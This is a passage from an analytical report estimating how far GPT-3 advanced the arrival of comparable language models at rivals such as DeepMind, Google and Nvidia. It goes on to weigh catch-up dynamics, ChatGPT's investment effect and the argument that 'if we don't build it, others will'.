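| 6 months | 20 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 18 months | 32 months | 37 months | 25 months |

Without GPT-3, DeepMind would have had a comparable model 13 months after the actual publication date of OpenAI's paper. That figure may be useful for judging the effect of publishing, but the 20 months in the second column is how much sooner the technology existed.

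The 20-month estimate depends on when OpenAI finished training GPT-3, which is uncertain. If it finished in February 2020 instead, the estimate falls to 16 months. Gopher is also a poor comparison for estimates based on publication dates, because DeepMind was the slowest of the main rivals to publish. Google's paper on solving Python problems came out in August 2021. If GPT-3 sped up Google's chatbot team by three months to a year, a similar paper would have appeared without it between November 2021 and August 2022, or 18 to 27 months after the GPT-3 paper. Nvidia and Microsoft announced their models quickly to advertise chips and software, so they might have published first even if DeepMind had trained the first model. The public would then have learned of such a model sooner than the 25 months in the table.

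### Correcting for several rivals

A calculation for DeepMind alone ignores the chance that someone else would have got there first. In a simple model of this, each laboratory has the same constant chance of succeeding every month. If three laboratories each need 24 months on average, each has about a 1 in 24 chance in any month. Together they have about a 3 in 24 chance, so the average wait for the first success is

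24 / 3 = 8 months

A correction from 24 months to 8 would change the answer a great deal, but it assumes a constant monthly chance of success, which would make a laboratory as likely to succeed in the first month as in the twentieth. Every laboratory has to get approval, write software, collect text and then train for weeks. However many laboratories try, the first model can't arrive until one of them has finished these steps.

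Something similar is true if every laboratory is waiting for the same thing, such as cheaper chips or a convincing result from someone else. Suppose s months of the average wait m are common to all n laboratories, and each has its own constant monthly chance of success after that. The average wait for the first success is then

s + (m − s) / n

If three laboratories each take 24 months on average to succeed, and 12 of those months are common to all three, the first success comes after 16 months on average. If 18 months are common, it comes after 20.

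Shared doubts about scaling weaken the correction if they keep all the laboratories from starting until something changes everyone's mind. If they only slow every laboratory by the same factor, having three laboratories helps as much as before. For example, suppose each laboratory would take 12 months on average in a receptive field and 36 in a sceptical one, and the two are equally likely. The first success would then come after an average of 4 months or 12. The overall average is still 8 months, a third of the 24 that a single laboratory would average.

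There are good reasons to think the laboratories had a lot in common. In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier defines multiple discovery as people reaching the same result independently, but "probably partly via drawing on the same prior work". Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft read the same papers, which in 2019 gave them similar reasons to doubt that a much larger left-to-right model was worth its cost. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* points out that conference reviewers tended to reject engineering work for lacking novelty. Researchers at every laboratory depended on those conferences for their reputations, so they all had less reason to work on scaling.

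But their motives were quite different. Irving's team wanted models to test ideas for supervising AI, Google's chatbot team wanted better conversation, and Nvidia and Microsoft wanted to show off their systems. None of them had to believe that scaling would lead to general intelligence. Doubts about that would have held Nvidia back much less than they held back DeepMind, so some of the benefit of having several rivals should remain.

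The following rough dates for when each would have finished training without GPT-3 come from the earlier case histories, and the probabilities are guesses.

| Rival | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | January 2021 (25%) | June 2021 (55%) | June 2022 (20%) |
| Google's chatbot team | June 2021 (33%) | December 2021 (33%) | June 2022 (33%) |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | April 2021 (33%) | December 2021 (33%) | December 2022 (33%) |

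On these numbers, DeepMind alone takes 21 months on average, counting from October 2019. The first of the three rivals to finish takes 19 months on average if they are independent, and 21 if they are all early or all late together. The correction is therefore at most two months. This is far less than in the simple model, because here no rival can finish in the first year.

How much the rivals have in common matters more for the chance of a long delay. The chance that none of them has a model before June 2022 is 2% if they are independent and 20% if they move together. The true figure is probably in between, so a wait of two and a half years is unlikely but worth including in the range.

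### Ranges for the three counterfactuals

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based as much on judgement as on calculation. The central range should contain the true answer about half the time, and the wide range about nine times in ten. All the ranges measure the time from October 2019 until a laboratory other than OpenAI finishes training a GPT-3-like model.

| What OpenAI does | Central range | Wide range | Assumption that moves it most |
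|---|---|---|---|
| Trains GPT-3 but keeps it secret | 15 to 22 months | 12 to 32 months | How much rivals learn from rumours and former staff |
| Stops after GPT-2 and the scaling laws | 16 to 24 months | 12 to 36 months | Whether DeepMind's leaders pay for a large model anyway |
| Never scales language models | 24 to 36 months | 18 to 60 months | How soon Google's chatbot team tries much larger models |

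If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, the advance in the strict sense would be zero. The range in the table is instead how long OpenAI would have been the only one with such a model. It is slightly shorter than the range for a world without GPT-3, because news of the model would have leaked. If rumours alone had given DeepMind's managers the push that Irving remembers, Gopher would have arrived almost on schedule, after about 15 months. If they had needed to see the published results, secrecy would have delayed Gopher nearly as much as not building GPT-3 at all.

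For a world with GPT-2 and the scaling laws but no GPT-3, the central range runs from February to October 2021. The estimate depends mostly on whether DeepMind's leaders were ready to pay for a large model by the end of 2020. If they were, the wait is about 15 months. If they weren't, DeepMind's own wait could be as long as 32 months, and the estimate then depends on whether Google, Nvidia or Microsoft would have moved sooner. The low end of the wide range allows for a smaller DeepMind model in the autumn of 2020 that just passes Cottier's threshold. The high end, October 2022, requires all four companies to have held back, which is possible because they shared many of the same doubts.

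The range for a world where OpenAI never scales language models is the least certain. Google's chatbot team would still have been working on conversation, and it already had enough chips in 2019. But it might have kept training small models on the same text over and over. If the team had realized by 2020 that it should use much larger models, it could have had one in 2021. If that had taken until 2022, OpenAI's advance would probably be longer than the central range, unless another laboratory had fitted the scaling curves first and acted on them.

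This wait would probably not have lasted much beyond five years. GPT-3's training compute was average for a notable AI system by early 2023, according to the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to such systems of all kinds. The line includes some systems built after GPT-3, so it may rise a little faster than it would have without GPT-3. Even so, by October 2024 a training run of this size would have been cheap enough for a research group to try without risking the company's future, and many more groups could have afforded one.

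## What the estimate shows about racing between developers

GPT-3 probably arrived 16 to 24 months before another laboratory would have built such a model. The AI systems of 2026 didn't necessarily arrive that much earlier than they otherwise would have, because developers who start late can make up time. How much of the lead lasted matters for arguments about racing, because the people who worry about a race mostly worry about systems far more capable than GPT-3.

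### A lasting shift or a catch-up

If the advance was 15 months, slightly shorter than the central range, and caused a lasting shift, every later system also came 15 months sooner than it would have. Without GPT-3, the equivalent of GPT-4 would have come out in June 2024 instead of March 2023, and people in December 2026 would be using systems like those of September 2025.

The alternative is catch-up, in which late starters grow faster because chips have become cheaper and they have plenty of money left to spend. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Suppose developers who began 15 months late increased it g-fold a year instead. The equivalent of a system that really appeared s months after GPT-3 would then be late by this many months, until the delay reaches zero:

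delay = 15 − s × (1 − log 5 / log g)

| Growth in compute after the late start | Delay for a system from 2 years after GPT-3 | 4 years after | 6 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (lasting shift) | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 6-fold a year | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 8-fold a year | 10 months | 4 months | none |
| 10-fold a year | 8 months | 1 month | none |

Growth of 8-fold a year is plausible. Language models grew faster than that for a while after 2017 because they started small, and growth among the largest slowed only around mid-2020. If the largest models had still been small in 2021, the fast phase could have lasted longer. But OpenAI's own models contributed to that fast growth, so the field might have grown more slowly without them.

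The choice between the two models comes down to what drives progress. If x stands for how capable the best systems are, a lasting shift follows whenever the speed of progress depends only on x:

dx/dt = f(x)

A late start then delays the same history by 15 months, even if progress eventually becomes explosive. The delay shrinks if the speed of progress also rises with the calendar date, because some things, such as chips, improve whether or not anyone has built GPT-3.

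### What large companies could afford

In mid-2020, one commentator warned that AI might be in an overhang, meaning that companies had for some time been able to build a much more powerful system without realising it. The commentator put GPT-3's computing cost at $5 million, with perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 looked plausible. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose technology was much further from paying off.

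The $5 million figure was probably too low. Axios' *Big companies widen lead in AI research* (2020) reported an estimate of more than $10 million, close to Cottier's later figure of $12 million. By Cottier's figure, a run with 100 times the compute would have cost $1.2 billion, still only about 1% of what the three companies spent in a year.

The commentator expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months, but this didn't happen. GPT-4 came close, with roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute, but it appeared almost three years later and OpenAI built it. Chip supply was part of the problem, since by the commentator's own figures a hundredfold project would have used up about three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales. But rivals didn't build tenfold projects within months either. They could afford to, so having the money evidently wasn't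 enough to make them do it.

The same argument is a better reason to expect developers to catch up. At 5-fold growth a year, a 15-month delay leaves them 7.5-fold behind in compute. Closing the gap with a single run would have cost about $90 million at Cottier's price for GPT-3. Google's newer chips could do in seven weeks what the older ones did in twelve, which would cut the cost to about $53 million if they cost no more to use. A company with a $20 billion research budget could easily pay that. Each run later cost much more, which made fifteen months of growth far more expensive to make up, so most of the catching up would have had to happen in the first few years. The main obstacle would have been the reluctance that had kept these companies from building GPT-3.

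### Whether better methods would have waited

Compute explains only part of the progress since GPT-3. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same number of operations, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan was the first author of OpenAI's scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 320 times what GPT-3 took. The size of the delay today therefore depends heavily on whether better methods would have been developed without GPT-3.

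Many of them would probably have waited. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers could have collected and filtered web pages without GPT-3, but few would have done so on this scale before language models looked worth the effort. (The tests used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, so large models may have gained by different amounts.)

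The benefit of other improvements depends on scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grows as developers scale up. Laboratories still training small models would have benefited less from such improvements and had less reason to look for them.

But methods were improving long before GPT-3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. Even at the threefold rate, a GPT-3 trained 15 months later would have needed about three-quarters less compute.

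MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025, 16- to 60-fold a year, is the wrong rate to use here. It measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing achievement falls, and without GPT-3 there would have been no achievement to match. Using it would make catching up look almost effortless. A critic in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also pointed out that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

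AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to expect a lasting shift. The evaluator METR, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If developers need strong models to get this help, a late start delays the help as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI, using a model in which

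progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress only 46% faster. Tadepalli reasons that a company with AI-assisted researchers would also buy more computing power to test their ideas, and that after allowing for this, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. The rest comes from chips, which depend more on what year it is.

A lead measured in months can also shrink because progress speeds up, even if nobody is trying to close it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If this speedup would have come at the same time without OpenAI's bet, a gap that would take 15 months to cross at the old speed would take about 8 at the new one. But Epoch AI links the speedup to reasoning models, which build on strong language models, so without the bet it would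 probably have come later too.

A reasonable guess is that 5 to 11 months of a 15-month lead (between a third and three-quarters) has survived to 2026, though the lead could also have disappeared entirely or survived in full.

### ChatGPT's separate effect

GPT-3 mainly changed what researchers worked on, while ChatGPT, released two and a half years later, changed what executives and investors did. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, recounts that Google's management issued an internal "code red" in December 2022 and that Meta turned from virtual worlds to AI products. An estimated 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023. A few months later, Hassabis told his biographer, Mallaby, that this was "wartime".

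Adding these effects to GPT-3's would be a mistake, because OpenAI couldn't have made ChatGPT without a model of that kind. The useful comparison is with a world where OpenAI built the same models but didn't release ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and many people would have noticed then what language models could do. So ChatGPT by itself may have brought the boom forward by only a few months, though a paid or less convenient product might have taken longer to catch on.

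According to a review of Mallaby's biography, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

### Ten billion dollars and two weeks

The guess that extra investment from ChatGPT sped up AGI by one to two weeks comes from a 2023 argument between an AI safety researcher and a critic. The researcher had worked on training models with human ratings of their answers, a method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The critic thought this work had helped start a race between Google and Microsoft, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

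The researcher answered that people would soon have discovered how good the models were anyway. If we credit every cause in this way, including the transformer, OpenAI's existence and Microsoft's willingness to invest, the effects add up to many times the actual investment. It would be better to ask how many dollars were invested earlier than they otherwise would have been, and how much earlier.

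The critic then explained the $10 billion figure. Total AI investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023 and could vary by about half from year to year. Products might account for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8 to 20% of that to reach $10 billion. The researcher accepted the figure on such a broad definition of investment, where it meant a rise of 2 to 5%, and this led to the guess of one to two weeks. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks more likely, because the money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending did and there was some chance of a much fiercer race.

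The $10 billion figure is the weaker of the two steps. It started as an impression, and the later calculation shows only that it is possible. The total is also uncertain. Another participant noted that $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 people, while these companies have 100,000 to 200,000 staff each. The participant guessed that the major companies together would invest closer to $50 billion. If that were the total, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and the researcher's ratio would give 8 to 10 weeks.

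The second step, from money to time, is easier to check. If yearly investment grows g-fold a year, a lasting increase of a fraction r brings every later level of investment forward by

weeks gained = 52 × log(1 + r) / log g

When investment triples every year, a rise of 2 to 5% saves 0.9 to 2.3 weeks, very close to the researcher's guess. When investment grows by half each year, the same rise saves 2.5 to 6 weeks. If spending is flat and progress is proportional to it, an extra 2 to 5% over ten years would save about 10 to 25 weeks. One to two weeks is therefore a sensible figure for a small rise during a boom, but too low if ChatGPT set off a race that kept raising investment for years. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would lead a $500 billion data-centre programme, so the boom has become far larger than the $10 billion they were arguing about, whatever share of it is due to ChatGPT.

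The critic also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 raised total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If so, GPT-3's effect on later systems was larger than ChatGPT's, but neither side worked out how large.

### Fear of Google came before the bet

OpenAI was competing with Google before it had a notable language model. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that when he and Sam Altman agreed to found the company in 2015, Google had all the money, computers and talent. "There was no counterbalance," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He traced OpenAI's origin to a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of AI's.

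Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes how this fear created a need for money. In 2017, the founders considered adding a for-profit company while looking for enough funding to compete with Google and others. Musk had given $38 million in all, which would not have covered GPT-3 alone. Cottier estimates that it cost $49 million, including trial runs and failures.

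Both sides had reasons to shape this history. Musk wanted jurors to see a charity that had betrayed its purpose, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told them that Musk's real concern was winning the AI race with Google. But both sides agreed that Google was the rival, and the talks about a for-profit company took place before OpenAI released the first GPT. The rivalry therefore helped cause the bet on large language models, although the bet later made the rivalry much more intense.

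The founders were right about Google's resources but wrong about how it would use them. So were Luan and the other OpenAI staff who feared that a rival was close behind GPT-3. No known rival had a comparable model until more than a year after OpenAI probably finished GPT-3.

### "If we don't build it, others will"

Developers often justify building risky systems by saying that somebody else would build them anyway. They argue that rivals can build the system and would do so almost as soon, so holding back would achieve little except to hand the technology to someone less careful. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

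One argument for racing is that other developers would build the same model anyway, so one developer's restraint would make no difference. The first step holds for GPT-3, since Google and DeepMind could certainly have built it. The second step depends on how much OpenAI advanced the model's arrival. If the advance had been a few weeks or months, restraint would have made almost no difference, but if it had been five or ten years, the second step would have been plainly wrong. The likely figure of 16 to 24 months doesn't fully support either side, because others would have built such a model, but not soon enough to make OpenAI's decision irrelevant. If OpenAI had never scaled language models, the wait would have been two to three years, which is even harder to dismiss.

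In the same essay, Amodei argues for slowing down, and says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anyone who thinks a delay of that length would be valuable now can't dismiss 16 to 24 months as too short to matter.

The last step is weak in this case. Without OpenAI, the developer most likely to build a large language model first was DeepMind, which kept Gopher to itself for a year partly because it feared misuse. Google refused to release its chatbots. OpenAI's rivals may have been worse in other ways, but they were not in a greater hurry to release language models to the public.

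The argument may not be as weak in 2026, because the time a developer gains for the world by holding back depends on how close the next one is, and many companies can now build powerful models. Suppose five companies would each finish a system within a month of one another. Each could truthfully say that stopping alone would delay the system by at most a month. If all five stopped, the delay would last until a sixth company finished one, which might take a year. This is why Amodei proposes common limits, first among companies and then among governments. It is also a good reason not to treat "others will" as settling what a group of developers should do.

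### Was the race inevitable?

According to Deck, Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI chose to make its models and datasets ever larger when it could have tried to improve its networks and the quality of its text. She also argues that developers can still change course by building smaller models for specific tasks, paying data workers fairly and doing without enormous data centres.

The history of OpenAI's rivals supports Hao up to a point. In 2019 and 2020, Google spread its compute over several kinds of model, and DeepMind spent heavily on games. Later work on text quality also suggests that small models were a real alternative, since Patel and Han's efficiency gains came mostly from better data. But Hao gives OpenAI too much credit for discovering scaling laws, which Baidu's researchers had found in 2017. Deck adds that Google, Meta and other technology companies had pursued growth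 for two decades before ChatGPT. OpenAI could have chosen differently, but that doesn't mean the whole industry would have stayed with small models.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, according to the same review of his biography. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best developers together in a single team, a plan that OpenAI's founding helped to end. The reviewer isn't convinced that a race was inevitable, because in Mallaby's own account Musk and Altman started one for reasons that had little to do with China, and because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have managed to cooperate on nuclear treaties.

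The estimated advance can't settle this disagreement because it covers only when the technology arrived, and a race also requires competitors who react to one another. Without OpenAI, the first large language models might have arrived two or three years later. There might also have been much less public competition around them, because Google and DeepMind had the same parent company. But Shazeer and De Freitas left Google to start a chatbot company, and others would probably have done something similar once the models were good enough. OpenAI may well have affected the form of the race more than whether one happened.

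In the fictional quiet timeline, cloud companies leave safety to their customers, and the author concludes that a later discovery would by default mean faster progress and far less attention to safety. The faster progress is ordinary catch-up. But the lack of attention to safety comes from the story's premise that nobody had worried about it, so the story doesn't show how much attention safety would have received if only OpenAI had been missing.

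Amodei (2026) calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Replying to a later Amodei essay, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. The two claims about inevitability are more compatible than they sound. Somebody would very likely have built large language models within a few years, but we can infer little from that about who would have controlled them or under what rules.

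### Earlier isn't the same as worse

Even if we were certain that OpenAI brought large language models forward by 15 months, that wouldn't show whether it did harm. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has an obvious interest in this view because he helped build GPT-3, but that doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

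If he is right, the length of time researchers have to study strong models before dangerous ones arrive is what matters. A lasting shift moves that period without changing its length, while catch-up shortens it. In the 8-fold case above, a system that really came 48 months after GPT-3 would have arrived 4 months later in the calendar, but only 37 months after the first GPT-3-like model. The world would have had 11 fewer months of experience with the models in between. Someone who expects safety research to come mainly from experiments might prefer the early start.

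Someone who puts more hope in laws, international agreements or theory would prefer that large language models arrive later, since people can work on all three without the latest model. But people may not start that work until they have seen what AI can do, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave many of them their first reason to. Whether OpenAI's bet helped or hurt then depends on whether the alarm came early enough to make up for the faster progress.

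OpenAI's bet also brought forward the benefits of AI. If AI eventually cures a disease, a 15-month delay would mean 15 more months of deaths from it. The bet also brought forward harms that have already occurred, such as the poor pay and working conditions of people who filter disturbing text for language models. Hao interviewed a Kenyan worker who had earned less than $13 a day doing this for OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. A later start would have postponed this work, but would have improved it only if the company doing it had chosen to pay more.

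*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do. Judging OpenAI likewise depends on how it developed its models as well as on how early. A developer could reach GPT-3 two years early and spend those years on safeguards, or reach it on schedule and release it carelessly.
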